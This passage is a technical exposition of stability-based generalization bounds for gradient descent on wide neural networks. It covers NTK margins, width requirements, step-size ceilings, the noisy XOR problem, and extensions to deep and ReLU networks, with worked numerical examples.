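Inserting the training-loss bound into the stability bound gives the general theorem. If m ≥ 64²B₂²R⁴‖v − w₀‖⁴, then

E[L(w_T) − L_S(w_T)] ≤ (8B₁²R²/n) · E[ηT · L_S(v) + 2‖v − w₀‖²]

The reference v may depend on the sample. This bound has a squared distance where the convex bound 2G²ηT/n, with G = B₁R, has the training time.

It remains to find good weights close to w₀. Let g(ε) be a distance from w₀ at which some weights have training loss at most ε. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization, Generalization and Differential Privacy Bounds for Gradient Descent on Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, take the smallest such distance. Taheri and Thrampoulidis require only that one decreasing function g works for almost every training sample, an assumption they call realizability. Choosing ε = 1/T, they obtain

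- width: m ≥ 64²B₂²R⁴ · g(1/T)⁴
- expected gap: at most 24B₁²R² · g(1/T)²/n
- training loss: at most 2/T + 5g(1/T)²/(2ηT)

The step size must also satisfy η ≤ g(1)² and η ≤ g(1)²/L_S(w₀). The required width now depends on how quickly g grows as the target loss shrinks.

### Data with an NTK margin

For data with NTK margin γ and initial outputs of at most C in size, the distance given earlier serves as g:

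g(ε) = (2C + log(1/ε))/γ

For C ≥ 1 and a step size of at most 3 that also meets the earlier limit, the theorem becomes

- width: m ≥ 64²B₂²R⁴(2C + log T)⁴/γ⁴
- expected gap: at most 24B₁²R²(2C + log T)²/(γ²n)
- training loss: at most 5(2C + log T)²/(γ²ηT)

With a constant step size and about n steps, the population loss is of order 1/(γ²n) up to logarithmic factors, which is the optimal order for linearly separable data. Slightly longer training also removes all training errors, because once L_S is below (log 2)/n, every training example has a loss below log 2 and is therefore classified correctly.

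The table shows how much more slowly the new width condition grows than powers of the training time. It sets C = η = 1 and omits all constants and the margin.

| Steps T | (2 + log T)⁴ | T² | T³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,900 | 10⁴ | 10⁶ |
| 10,000 | 15,800 | 10⁸ | 10¹² |
| 1,000,000 | 62,600 | 10¹² | 10¹⁸ |

A network of fixed width still has a limit on its training time T, but the limit grows exponentially with γm^(1/4).

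The omitted constants are large enough to reverse the comparison for short runs. For softplus with R = C = 1, γ = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the classification condition requires about 40 billion neurons. Richards and Rabbat's condition for the gap, (B₂R²ηT)², requires about 6 million, and it remains weaker until T reaches about 1.7 million. However, it guarantees only a gap of order ηT/n. Their condition for the excess risk, of order (ηT)⁴, requires about 600 trillion neurons at T = 10,000.

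### Linearly separable data

We can compute g by hand in one case. Suppose a unit vector u satisfies y⟨u, x⟩ ≥ γ for every example, so that a linear classifier separates the raw inputs. Also suppose the network uses tanh, half of its output signs aⱼ are +1 and half are −1, and all hidden weights start at zero.

As the reference, set every hidden weight vector to aⱼαu for some α > 0. Because tanh is an odd function, all neurons then push the output in the same direction:

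y · f(w, x) = √m · tanh(α · y⟨u, x⟩) ≥ √m · tanh(αγ)

For arguments between 0 and 1, tanh(a) is at least a/2. Choosing α = 2 log(1/ε)/(γ√m) therefore makes the right side at least log(1/ε), provided that αγ ≤ 1, which means m ≥ 4 log²(1/ε). The loss on every example is then at most log(1 + ε) ≤ ε. The distance from the starting point is α√m, so

g(ε) = 2 log(1/ε)/γ

For γ = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the reference lies at a distance of about 27.6, although each weight vector has a length of only 0.28.

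Since g(1) = 0 here, the step-size condition η ≤ g(1)² would allow no training. Applying the general theorem directly at ε = 1/T avoids this and bounds the generalization gap by (8R²/n)(η + 8 log²T/γ²), at a width of order log⁴T/γ⁴.

This example illustrates the calculation but involves no nonlinear learning. Because the neurons' weights start at zero, neurons with the same output sign receive identical updates, and those with opposite signs receive opposite updates. At every step t, the network therefore equals √m · tanh(⟨u_t, x⟩) for a single vector u_t, so its decision boundary is linear.

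### The noisy XOR problem

No linear classifier solves the exclusive-or (XOR) problem. In the noisy version, exactly one of the first two coordinates is nonzero, with value 1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first coordinate is nonzero and −1 if the second is. The other d − 2 coordinates are random signs unrelated to the label. These coordinates are the noise, and all the labels are correct. There are 2^d possible inputs, and dividing each by √(d − 1) gives it norm 1.

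A linear activation would make the gradient features linear in x, and no vector could separate the classes. The margin comes from the activation's curvature. Suppose that σ is convex and that its second derivative is at least μ between −2 and 2. For standard Gaussian initial weights and a width of at least order d³, Taheri and Thrampoulidis proved that, with high probability, the NTK margin is at least

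γ = μ/(80d)

The same initialization gives C of order √d, because the bound on the initial outputs must hold at all 2^d inputs at once. Up to logarithmic factors, this makes C²/(γ²n) of order d³/n and C⁴/γ⁴ of order d⁶. So gradient descent reaches a population loss of order d³/n after about n steps, with about d⁶ neurons.

The initial outputs alone account for part of these orders. Pairing each neuron with one that has the same initial weights and the opposite output sign makes these outputs zero, which would lower the orders to d²/n and d⁴. Taheri and colleagues likewise give about d² as the number of examples XOR data require in the NTK regime. The constants are again large. For softplus, μ is about 0.1 and γ is 1/(800d), so 1/γ² alone contributes a factor of 640,000d².

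### Losses with polynomial tails

The logarithm in the width condition depends on how fast the loss falls for confident predictions. If the loss falls like s^(−k) for large s, the size of its derivative is k/s times the loss, so the derivative is small whenever the loss is, and the curvature argument still works. But the weights have to move farther, because a training loss of 1/T requires outputs of about T^(1/k), compared with log T for the logistic loss. At T = 10,000, this is 100 for k = 2 and 10 for k = 4, compared with 9.2 for the logistic loss.

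Because g is proportional to the required output, Taheri and Thrampoulidis obtain a gap of order T^(2/k)/n and a width of order T^(4/k) for a fixed margin. For k = 2, these are T/n and T², the orders Richards and Rabbat obtained without using any decay of the loss. With T = n, the bound on the gap goes to zero as n grows only if k is greater than 2.

The training-loss result also covers the exponential loss e^(−s), which decays as fast as the logistic loss. The gap theorem does not cover it, because the slope of the exponential loss is unbounded for misclassified examples.

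### What the result assumes

The margin γ must hold for almost every training sample. This is a strong condition on the distribution, since a large sample from two overlapping classes will contain nearly identical inputs with opposite labels. Wang and colleagues measured the NTK margin at random initialization on synthetic datasets with a gap between the classes. For their widest ReLU networks, it was about 0.028 on XOR-type data and 0.011 on a checkerboard pattern, so 1/γ² is about 1,200 and 8,000, respectively. A larger sample can only reduce the margin.

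Label noise makes the margin shrink as n grows. To see this, suppose that the labels are independent random signs. If a unit vector separates the sample with margin γ, averaging the n inequalities gives

γ ≤ ‖(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ∇f(w₀, xᵢ)‖

For random signs, the expected square of the right side is at most B₁²R²/n, so γ is typically no larger than about B₁R/√n. The factor B₁²R²/(γ²n) in the gap bound is then at least about 1 for every n, and the width condition grows like n². If errors flip only a fraction p of the labels at random, putting half the total weight on the flipped examples in a similar average limits γ to about B₁R/√(4p(1 − p)n), so the gap bound still does not go to zero as n grows.

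The width must still be large if the reference does not fit the noise. The reference's training loss then stays near some positive value L*, so the summed loss grows like ηT · L*, and keeping the accumulated expansion below a constant again requires a width of order (ηT)². For noisy data, Taheri and colleagues prove an excess risk of order 1/√n after √n steps, but they require a width of order n^(3D+3) for D hidden layers, which is n⁶ for one hidden layer.

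The proof also relies on a smooth activation, but the rate does not seem to depend on smoothness. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) cites a bound of the same order, 1/(γ²n), for shallow ReLU networks, derived from Rademacher complexity instead of stability.

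## What do step size, training time and the activation's Lipschitz constant do to the bounds?

The bounds for two-layer networks require a step size η below a threshold of order 1/ρ, where ρ is the smoothness constant of the training loss. Below that threshold, the regression bounds depend mainly on the training time ηT, and the classification bound depends only on log T. The activation's Lipschitz constant B₁ limits the size of the gradients. B₂, the bound on its second derivative, determines how wide the network must be.

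### The step-size ceiling

The ceiling keeps the training loss falling. If the loss is smooth with constant ρ, one step of gradient descent gives

L_S(w_{t+1}) ≤ L_S(w_t) − η(1 − ρη/2) ‖∇L_S(w_t)‖²

The guaranteed decrease in the loss per gradient step is largest at η = 1/ρ and falls to zero at η = 2/ρ. Keeping η ≤ 2/ρ also keeps two training runs close, because if the average Hessian between them had an eigenvalue above 2/η, a step would reverse the sign of their difference along that eigenvector and enlarge it.

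For a wide network, ρ depends mostly on the slope of the activation. It is B₁²R² + B₂R²/√m in the classification theorem of Taheri and Thrampoulidis, and about R²(B₁² + B₀B₂) in regression. Neither expression grows with the sample size or the training time. Taheri and Thrampoulidis bound the second derivative of the logistic loss by 1, although its maximum is 1/4. With 1/4, their smoothness argument would allow steps of nearly 4/(B₁²R²).

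The logistic loss becomes flatter as the network fits the data, because its second derivative is never larger than the loss. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is therefore at most (B₁²R² + B₂R²/√m) · L_S(w). With B₁ = R = 1 and a training loss of 0.01, a wide network could take a step of nearly 100 without raising the loss. The theorem assumes a constant step size, so its bound does not benefit from this flattening.

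### Training time

The regression bound of Richards and Kuzborskij depends on the step size η and the number of steps T only through their product and the average training loss. Taking 400 steps of size 0.25 therefore gives the same bound as taking 10,000 steps of size 0.01, if the average training loss is the same. In that case, the smaller steps require more computation without improving the guarantee.

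The classification bound contains log T because its proof compares gradient descent with weights whose training loss is 1/T. Choosing weights with training loss 1/(ηT) instead would replace log T with log(ηT), which matters when the steps are very small. With T = n = 10⁷, γ = 0.1 and B₁ = R = C = 1, reducing η from 1 to 0.01 would lower the bound on the gap from 0.079 to 0.044. But the bound on the training loss would rise from 0.008 to 0.46, so the smaller gap comes only from training less.

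### The slope of the activation

B₁ affects the gap bound through the size of the gradients. One factor of B₁R limits how far a training example can move the weights in one step, and another limits how much a given movement can change the loss. Before inserting the bound on the training loss, the classification proof gives

E[L(w_T) − L_S(w_T)] ≤ 2.7 · (ηB₁²R²/n) · Σ_{t<T} E L_S(w_t)

The step-size ceiling ensures that ηB₁²R² is at most 1, so B₁ drops out:

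E[L(w_T) − L_S(w_T)] ≤ (2.7/n) · Σ_{t<T} E L_S(w_t)

Taheri and colleagues make the same substitution for deeper networks. A steeper activation requires smaller steps, so it increases this bound only if the sum of the training losses grows.

B₁ is also a pessimistic measure of the gradients, because it is the activation's steepest slope. With softplus, inputs of norm 1 and standard Gaussian initial weights, the gradient of a wide network's output has a norm of about 0.54 at initialization, while B₁ = 1. The norm hardly changes during training if the network meets the width condition. Using this norm in place of B₁R would reduce the gap bound by a factor of about 3.4. Taheri and colleagues' bound for deeper networks already uses the initial gradient norm, plus 1/4.

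### The curvature of the activation

The required width is proportional to B₂², although B₂ does not appear in the classification gap bound. At the same margin, tanh needs about 9 times as many neurons as softplus, because B₂ is about 0.77 for tanh and 0.25 for softplus.

A sharpened softplus shows why the theorem excludes ReLU. The function log(1 + e^(bu))/b approaches ReLU as b grows and differs from it by at most (log 2)/b. Its B₁ stays at 1, while its B₂ is b/4. At b = 100 the function is within 0.007 of ReLU, yet the width condition is 10,000 times as strict as for ordinary softplus with the same margin. No finite width satisfies the condition in the limit as b goes to infinity.

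The underlying problem is that ReLU's slope jumps at zero. Suppose two runs have nearly identical weight vectors for one neuron, but on opposite sides of the boundary where ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ = 0. Then that neuron's contributions to the output gradient at x differ by ‖x‖/√m, however close the two vectors are. A multiplicative factor such as 1 + ηε cannot bound the growth in distance between the runs, because the growth does not shrink with the distance. Richards and Kuzborskij consider an extension to ReLU nontrivial for the related reason that their proof depends on controlling the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

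Low curvature can also be a disadvantage. On the noisy XOR problem, the proven margin is γ = μ/(80d), where μ is the activation's smallest second derivative near zero. Since μ is at most B₂, the factor B₂²/γ⁴ in the width condition is at least (80d)⁴/B₂², so a flatter activation requires more neurons. Mixing softplus with a linear function, cu + (1 − c) log(1 + eᵘ), has the same drawback. It multiplies both B₂ and the proven margin by 1 − c, so the gap bound and the required width both grow like 1/(1 − c)².

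### Does a smaller Lipschitz constant help?

A simple way to lower B₁ is to multiply the activation by a constant a < 1. This also multiplies B₂, the NTK margin γ and the initial outputs by a. The terms in the classification theorem change as follows:

- The ratio B₁²/γ² in the gap bound stays the same. The bound changes only through the initial output C, which appears in (2C + log T)².
- The step-size ceiling rises by a factor of about 1/a². The bound on the training loss contains 1/(γ²η), so at the new ceiling this factor is the same as before.
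- The factor B₂²/γ⁴ in the width condition rises by 1/a².

Halving the activation allows steps four times as large but requires up to four times as many neurons. More neurons are needed because the weights have to move twice as far to produce the same output, and the linearization error grows with the square of that distance. The smaller B₂ offsets only part of this increase in error.

Regression behaves the same way. The kernel shrinks in proportion to a², so the training time ηT has to grow in proportion to 1/a² to make the same progress, and B₁²ηT is unchanged. The sigmoid and tanh show a similar trade-off. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−u)) has B₁ = 1/4 and B₂ ≈ 0.096. With R = 1, it allows a step size of about 3.2 in a wide network, while tanh allows 0.28. But near u = 0 the sigmoid is a quarter as steep as tanh, which makes its kernel about 16 times smaller, and the larger step does not fully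 compensate for this.

Choosing a > 1 reverses the trade-off and can reduce the required width. If pairs of neurons cancel each other's initial outputs, scaling up the activation leaves the gap bound unchanged, and the required width falls like 1/a². Chizat and colleagues described this as lazy training through scale instead of width. Without the cancellation, the initial outputs also grow and eventually increase both the gap bound and the required width.

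Only a larger ratio γ/(B₁R) would give a real improvement in the gap bound, and rescaling the activation cannot change this ratio. The ratio is at most 1, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 would divide the gap bound by 4. It depends on how well the initial gradients separate the classes, and therefore on both the data and the activation.

### The margin bound in numbers

Take softplus, with B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 1/4, and set R = 1, γ = 0.1, C = 1 and T = n = 10⁷. Then 2C + log T is about 18.1, and the theorem of Taheri and Thrampoulidis gives

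- expected gap: at most 24 · 18.1² / (0.1² · 10⁷) ≈ 0.08
- width: at least 64² · (1/4)² · 18.1⁴ / 0.1⁴ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹¹

With a step size near 1, the training loss is at most about 0.008, so the expected population loss is below 0.09, compared with 0.69 for a network that always outputs zero. But with 100 input coordinates, the network would have about 28 trillion weights. The sample also has to be large, since with T = n the gap bound falls below 0.69 only when n exceeds about 850,000.

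The next table shows how the guarantees change when one quantity changes and the others stay fixed. In the last row, C stays at 1.

| Change | Bound on the gap | Required width | Step-size ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double n | halves | same | same |
| Double T | rises 8% | rises 16% | same |
| Double B₁ | × 4 | same | ÷ 4 |
| Double B₂ | same | × 4 | almost the same |
| Halve γ | × 4 | × 16 | same |
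| Multiply the activation by ½ | same | × 4 | × 4 |

The margin has the largest effect. Wang and colleagues measured a margin of 0.028 for ReLU networks on XOR-type data. With that margin, the gap bound in this example would be about 1.0, and the required width would be 4.5 × 10¹³.

### Large steps on the XOR problem

Networks can learn some problems from far fewer examples if their weights move a long way. Taheri and colleagues demonstrated this with a quadratic activation:

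f(w, x) = (1/(2m)) Σⱼ aⱼ⟨wⱼ, x⟩²

Each input consists of d random signs, and the label is the product of the first two. This is the noisy XOR problem again, with the first two coordinates rotated by 45 degrees and rescaled. The loss is −y·f(w, x), the step size is η = m, and each step uses a fresh batch of examples.

They proved that after about log d steps the network classifies almost all new inputs correctly. It needs d examples in total, up to logarithmic factors, whereas they give d² examples and d² steps for the NTK regime. The width m can stay constant as d grows, but the guarantee may then fail with a probability of up to e^(−m/16), which is 0.29 for m = 20, plus terms that vanish for large d.

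The average update over all inputs explains why so few steps are enough. It changes only the two coordinates that determine the label:

wⱼ(1) ← wⱼ(1) + (η/m) aⱼ wⱼ(2)

wⱼ(2) ← wⱼ(2) + (η/m) aⱼ wⱼ(1)

Suppose η = m and aⱼ = +1. The first step makes the two coordinates equal, and each later step doubles both. The neuron then responds strongly only when x(1) = x(2), that is, when the label is +1. If aⱼ = −1, the first step makes the coordinates negatives of each other, and the neuron responds to inputs with label −1. Each coordinate starts at about 1/√d and reaches about √d after log₂ d doublings. The other d − 2 coordinates keep a combined norm of about 1, so the two relevant ones dominate. The rest of the proof shows that the noise from finite batches grows more slowly.

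The network has left the NTK regime by then, because its weight vectors have grown in length from about 1 to about √d. Its gradient features now depend mainly on the two relevant coordinates. At initialization, the kernel of a wide network is proportional to ⟨x, x′⟩², which gives equal weight to all d(d − 1)/2 products of two different coordinates. The label is just one of these products.

The step size η = m isn't directly comparable with the earlier ceiling, since this network's output has the factor 1/(2m) instead of 1/√m. Averaged over all inputs, the loss is

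−(1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ wⱼ(1) wⱼ(2)

and its Hessian has eigenvalues 1/m, −1/m and 0. A step of size m is therefore exactly 1/ρ for the average loss. The negative eigenvalue is what rules out the earlier stability argument. A step can double the distance between two runs at any width, which compounds to a factor of d after log₂ d steps. That same expansion is how the network learns the relevant coordinates. The proof of Taheri and colleagues uses no stability argument, and it does not need one, because training never reuses an example. It compares the weights directly with the path they would follow if every step averaged over all inputs.

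The stated result is asymptotic. Each batch must contain at least d·log¹⁴ d examples, and log¹⁴ d is smaller than d only when d exceeds about 10²⁴. In the experiments, a network with 20 neurons reached nearly zero test error with batches of only 6d examples.

### Training above the ceiling

Practical networks often train with a step size η that is too large for the classical theory. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical pattern, in which the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian oscillates around 2/η and often exceeds it while the training loss continues to fall. Such steps would make gradient descent diverge on a quadratic loss, but with the logistic loss, training can recover because the curvature falls along with the loss.

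*Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Marion and Bartlett, 2025) proves that large steps can speed up training for a linear model on separable data. The training loss includes a penalty (κ/2)‖w‖². With steps of order κ^(−1/3), the loss may rise and fall at first, but gradient descent converges in about κ^(−2/3) steps, compared with about 1/κ for small steps. With n training examples, large steps reduce the number of steps needed to minimize the best known upper bound on the population loss from about n to about n^(2/3). For a million examples, that is about 10,000 steps instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

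Large steps do not weaken the stability guarantee at convergence here, because the penalized loss has a single minimizer and gradient descent reaches it with any step size for which it converges. With inputs of norm at most 1, the minimizers for two samples that differ in one example are at most 2/(κn) apart, and the expected gap at convergence is at most 2/(κn). For n = 10⁶ and κ = 0.001, the expected gap is at most 0.002, and large steps reduce the number of steps from about 1,000 to about 100, ignoring constants.

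This shortcut doesn't work for an unpenalized wide network, because its final weights depend on the path training takes. Bounding that path step by step gives loose bounds when the step size is above the ceiling. For example, in a linear model with the logistic loss, R = 1 and η = 20, the curvature can be as large as 1/4, so one step can multiply the distance between two runs by up to |1 − 20/4| = 4. Over twenty steps, the bound on that distance grows by a factor of about 10¹².

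Recent work has therefore made more progress on the training loss than on the gap. In *SGD with Large Learning Rates*, Emmanouilidis, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved that stochastic gradient descent with a step size proportional to T reaches a training loss of order 1/T² after T steps, compared with 1/T for small steps. Once the loss is low enough, the same step size becomes stable and, with high probability, remains so. They do not bound the population loss, and their result covers only two-layer networks trained on linearly separable data. The activation's slope must also stay between α and 1, where α > 1/(1 + γ) and γ is now the margin of the linear classifier. For γ = 0.1, the slope cannot fall below 0.91, so the activation is almost linear.

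*Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) obtains a stability bound with larger steps than the general nonconvex theory allows. It studies networks in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^H, including some ReLU networks. For H = 3, the step size can shrink like 1/√t instead of 1/t. Over a million steps, step sizes of η_t = 1/√t sum to a training time of about 2,000, compared with 14.4 for η_t = 1/t.

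Their argument uses the fact that only the direction of the weights affects the predicted class. A step of size η_t changes the direction as much as a step of size η_t‖w_t‖^(H−2) would on the unit sphere. If the weights shrink during training, this effective step can still fall like 1/t. Training therefore moves much less on the sphere than the total of 2,000 suggests. The theorem bounds the gap after rescaling the weights to norm 1, so it does not apply to the loss of the original network.

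Another approach gives guarantees that improve with larger steps. Gradient descent can settle at a typical minimum only if the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian there is at most 2/η, so a larger step size η leaves fewer possible endpoints. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) bounds the gap for all ReLU networks that satisfy this condition at once. "Stable" here means that gradient descent returns to the minimum after a small disturbance of the weights, not that the result changes little when a training example is replaced. Wu and colleagues point out that work of this kind assumes that training with large steps converges, which is difficult to prove.

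Tuci and colleagues bound the largest generalization gap over the set of weights that a stochastic optimizer keeps visiting in the long run, so they do not require convergence to a single point. Their bound depends on a fractal dimension, which they compute from how strongly a training step stretches some directions and shrinks others. This dimension can be much smaller than the number of weights, but it does not measure how the weights would change if one training example were different.

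## Do the bounds extend to deeper networks, other activations and other training methods?

With smooth activations, the stability argument extends to any number of hidden layers, but the width condition becomes much stricter with depth. The argument fails for ReLU, and the available stability results for ReLU networks concern other settings. Much of the argument still applies to other architectures and training methods, but each requires an additional condition.

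### Curvature in a deep network

With one hidden layer and fixed output weights, the Hessian of the output has norm at most B₂R²/√m everywhere. In a deeper network, the weights of different layers multiply one another, so the curvature depends on the weights. For example, if f = abc is the product of three weights, its mixed second derivative with respect to a and b is c, so the curvature grows with |c|.

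Taheri and colleagues study D hidden layers of m neurons, with inputs of norm at most 1 and an activation that satisfies B₁ = B₂ = 1 and σ(0) = 0. Gradient descent trains every layer, including the output weights, from standard Gaussian initial values. The proof relies on a bound that Liu, Zhu and Belkin published in 2020 in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*. With high probability over the initial weights, every w within distance r of w₀ satisfies

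‖∇²f(w, x)‖ ≤ β_D r^(3D)/√m

where β_D depends only on the depth and grows at most exponentially with it. (The bound is meant for r ≥ 1, since the curvature at w₀ itself is not zero.) A wider network still has less curvature, but the distance matters far more than the width. At r = 10, the factor r^(3D) is 1,000 for one hidden layer and 10⁹ for three.

### Induction along the training path

With the logistic loss, the downward curvature of the training loss is again proportional to the loss, now with the factor β_D r^(3D)/√m. The curvature bound is useful only if the weights stay near w₀, but the proof that they stay there uses the curvature bound. Taheri and colleagues avoid this circularity by induction over the training steps. Let v be a reference network with low training loss, and let r₀ = ‖v − w₀‖.

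1. Suppose that all weights up to step t lie within 3r₀ of both w₀ and v. Every point between w_t and v then lies within 3r₀ of w₀, so the curvature bound applies with r = 3r₀.
2. If √m ≥ 2β_D(3r₀)^(3D+2), the curvature factor times the squared distance is at most 1/2. Local quasi-convexity then limits the loss between w_t and v to 4/3 of the larger endpoint value.
3. Comparing the training loss with that of v, as for one hidden layer, gives ‖w_{t+1} − v‖² ≤ 4r₀².
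4. The new weights therefore lie within 2r₀ of v and within 3r₀ of w₀, and the induction continues.

For the gap, the proof must also cover the segment between two training runs, which can be 6r₀ apart. The theorem therefore requires

m ≥ 4β_D²(6r₀)^(6D+4)

The squared curvature bound contributes 6D to the exponent, and the squared distance in step 2 contributes the other 4. The reference must satisfy r₀² ≥ ηT·L_S(v) and r₀² ≥ ηL_S(w₀), and the step size must be small enough that no step raises the training loss. The results are

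- training loss: at most 4r₀²/(ηT)
- expected gap: at most 9(G₀ + 1/4)²r₀²/n

Here G₀ is the network's Lipschitz constant at initialization, the largest norm of ∇f(w₀, x) over all inputs. The added 1/4 covers the change in that norm during training.

As with one hidden layer, the step-size ceiling cancels the gradient norm if we keep the sum of the training losses in the bound:

E[L(w_T) − L_S(w_T)] ≤ (2.2/n) · Σ_{t<T} E L_S(w_t)

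The bound does not depend explicitly on width or depth. A network whose training loss averages 0.05 over 1,000 steps on 12,000 examples has a bound of about 0.009. Depth still affects the largest allowed step size and how fast the training loss falls.

If the data have NTK margin γ, the reference lies at distance (2C + log T)/γ, and after about n steps the population loss is of order e^(O(D))/(γ²n), up to logarithmic factors. The required width is a large power of log n. The table uses T = 10⁷, γ = 0.1 and C = B₂ = R = β_D = 1.

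| Network | Power of the distance | Effect of halving γ on the width | Required width |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, output weights fixed | 4 | × 16 | 4 × 10¹² |
| One hidden layer, all weights trained | 10 | × 1,024 | 10³¹ |
| Two hidden layers | 16 | × 65,536 | 10⁴⁹ |
| Three hidden layers | 22 | × 4.2 million | 10⁶⁷ |

At these widths the network is almost exactly linear in its weights. The linearization error of the output stays below 1/128 for one hidden layer and below 1/1,024 for two, compared with 1/8 in Taheri and Thrampoulidis's theorem. The bounds also do not improve directly with depth. Extra layers can help only by shortening the distance to a good reference, for example through a larger margin, and Taheri and colleagues leave open whether they do.

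### The exponential factor

The factor e^(O(D)) comes from an upper bound on G₀. The gradient with respect to one layer is a product of the signal that reaches the layer from below and the derivative that returns from above. Both pass through random weight matrices, and each matrix, divided by √m, can stretch a vector by at most some constant c₀. This gives

G₀ ≤ √(D + 1) · c₀^D

For a square Gaussian matrix, c₀ is about 2. With ten hidden layers, the bound on G₀² is then about 11.5 million.

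This is probably far too pessimistic. After division by √m, a Gaussian matrix stretches a few directions by a factor of 2 but leaves the length of a typical vector almost unchanged. In the infinite-width limit, ‖∇f(w₀, x)‖² equals the kernel value K(x, x). For an activation with B₁ = 1 and σ(0) = 0, each of the D + 1 layers of weights contributes at most 1 to K(x, x), so the squared norm is at most 11 for ten hidden layers. Measuring G₀ directly would therefore give a much smaller gap bound, but it would not remove β_D from the width condition.

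### Noisy labels in deep networks

For noisy labels, Taheri and colleagues stop training after T = √n steps and compare the result with the weights w* that have the smallest population loss:

E L(w_T) ≤ (1 + 4/√n) · (L(w*) + ‖w* − w₀‖²/(η√n) + ‖w* − w₀‖²/(n√n) + 1/√n)

If ‖w* − w₀‖ stays bounded, this gives the excess risk of order 1/√n mentioned earlier, at a width of order n^(3D+3).

We can recover this power by counting factors of T. The proof bounds the distance from w₀ by adding up the largest possible steps, so the distance is of order T and the curvature is of order T^(3D)/√m. Multiplying the curvature by the squared distance gives an extra training error of order T^(3D+2)/√m. This is no larger than 1/T once m ≥ T^(6D+6), which is n^(3D+3).

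A tighter distance estimate should reduce the exponent. The descent argument used for regression limits the distance to order √(ηT), as long as the loss stays smooth along the path. The same calculation then gives m ≥ T^(3D+4), or n^((3D+4)/2). For two hidden layers, the requirement would be n⁵ instead of n⁹.

### Stronger output scaling

*Generalization Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2023) studies regression with the squared loss, using networks in which the sum over neurons is multiplied by 1/m^c. Setting c = 1/2 gives the NTK scaling, and c = 1 gives the mean-field scaling, which allows feature learning.

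With one hidden layer and ηT ≤ n, their width condition for the gap falls from order (ηT)³ at c = 1/2 to order ηT at c = 1. The excess risk is of order

(ηT·m^(1−2c)/n) · L(w*) + Λ

where Λ again measures how well weights near w₀ can do. The proof also removes an awkward assumption in the analysis of Lei and colleagues, that no earlier step has a lower population loss than the reference. It uses the fact that no weights can have a population loss below L(w*), so any advantage over the reference is at most Λ.

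Wang and colleagues' conclusion that stronger scaling reduces the need for width holds at a fixed training time, or for a fixed bound on the norm of w*, but not for a fixed function. They assume ‖w*‖ ≤ m^(1/2−μ) for some μ between 0 and 1 and obtain an excess risk of order 1/√n with a width of order n^(3/(2(6μ+2c−3))). For a given μ, a larger c lowers this width. But the output of the best network, w*, can differ from a constant by at most order m^(1−c−μ), so when c + μ exceeds 1, this network approaches a constant function as it widens.

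For c below 3/4, the result requires c + μ ≥ 1, and the target function fades unless c + μ = 1. In that case, the required width is of order n^(3/(2(3−4c))), which rises from n^1.5 at c = 1/2 to n^2.5 at c = 0.6. The exponent grows without limit as c approaches 3/4. For c ≥ 3/4, every function that the result covers fades. Stronger scaling therefore increases the width needed to learn a given function, as in the earlier calculation for the linearized model.

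With two hidden layers, the smoothness constant of the loss depends on the size of the weights. Wang and colleagues first prove a crude bound, ‖w_t − w₀‖ ≤ ηt·m^(2c−1), by induction. In a wide enough network this keeps the smoothness constant bounded, and the usual estimate of order √(ηt) follows. At c = 1/2, the NTK scaling, the induction gives a factor of 2^t instead, so the theorem does not cover this case and they leave it open.

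For c ≥ 9/16, these results give an excess risk of order 1/√n with a width of order (ηT)⁴. For c closer to 1/2, the power of ηT rises to 1/(4c − 2), which is 12.5 at c = 0.52. The full condition on the width also contains powers of the norm of the initial weights, which grows with the width for standard Gaussian weights. The result also assumes μ ≥ 1/2. Weights this small can change the output through both layers by at most order m^(1−2c), so for every permitted c the best network must again approach a constant. These results are therefore a weak substitute for a theorem on deep regression in the NTK regime.

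### ReLU networks

The jump in ReLU's slope rules out an expansion factor of the form 1 + ηε. Ma and colleagues, whose theorem for homogeneous networks covers some ReLU networks, allow for the jump by requiring only that the gradient of the loss stay within some ζ of the gradient of a smooth function on the unit sphere. This deviation adds a fixed amount to the separation at each step, rather than a multiple of the current separation. Their argument does not depend on width.

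If ζ does not shrink as n grows, the bound is useful only for T much smaller than n, which is less than one pass over the data. Even with ζ = 0 the gain is small. The bound is then of order T^(q/(q+1))/n, where q depends on the smoothness and range of the loss. In the paper's example q is at least 34, so the bound is close to T/n, and with a million training examples it is useful for about 1.5 passes, ignoring constants. The theorem also requires the training loss to stay above half the smallest population loss on the sphere, which excludes networks that fit noisy labels exactly.

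A different approach drops gradient descent and studies only where training might end. El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, consider the deep ReLU network with the smallest weight norm among all those that output exactly the training labels, +1 or −1. They compare the outputs of two such networks on a new input, not their weights. Swapping neurons therefore does no harm, and the loss need not be smooth or Lipschitz in the weights. Their theorem has three conditions:

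- Some network of the same width, and no deeper, fits the data with every weight matrix of norm at most M, however large n is.
- Some weight matrix, the k-th, is almost of rank one. The ratio of its Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of its squared entries) to its largest singular value is at most 1 + aε.
- The part of the network before that matrix is stable. Projected onto the matrix's leading direction, its output changes by at most ε with probability 1 − β when one training example changes, where ε falls like a power of 1/n.

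If n is large enough, the output of the whole network then changes by at most a constant times

(1 + M^(2D+3−k) + a·M^(3D+4−k)) · ε

with the same probability. For M = 2, four hidden layers and k = 2, the factor is 513 when the matrix has rank exactly one and about 16,900 when a = 1.

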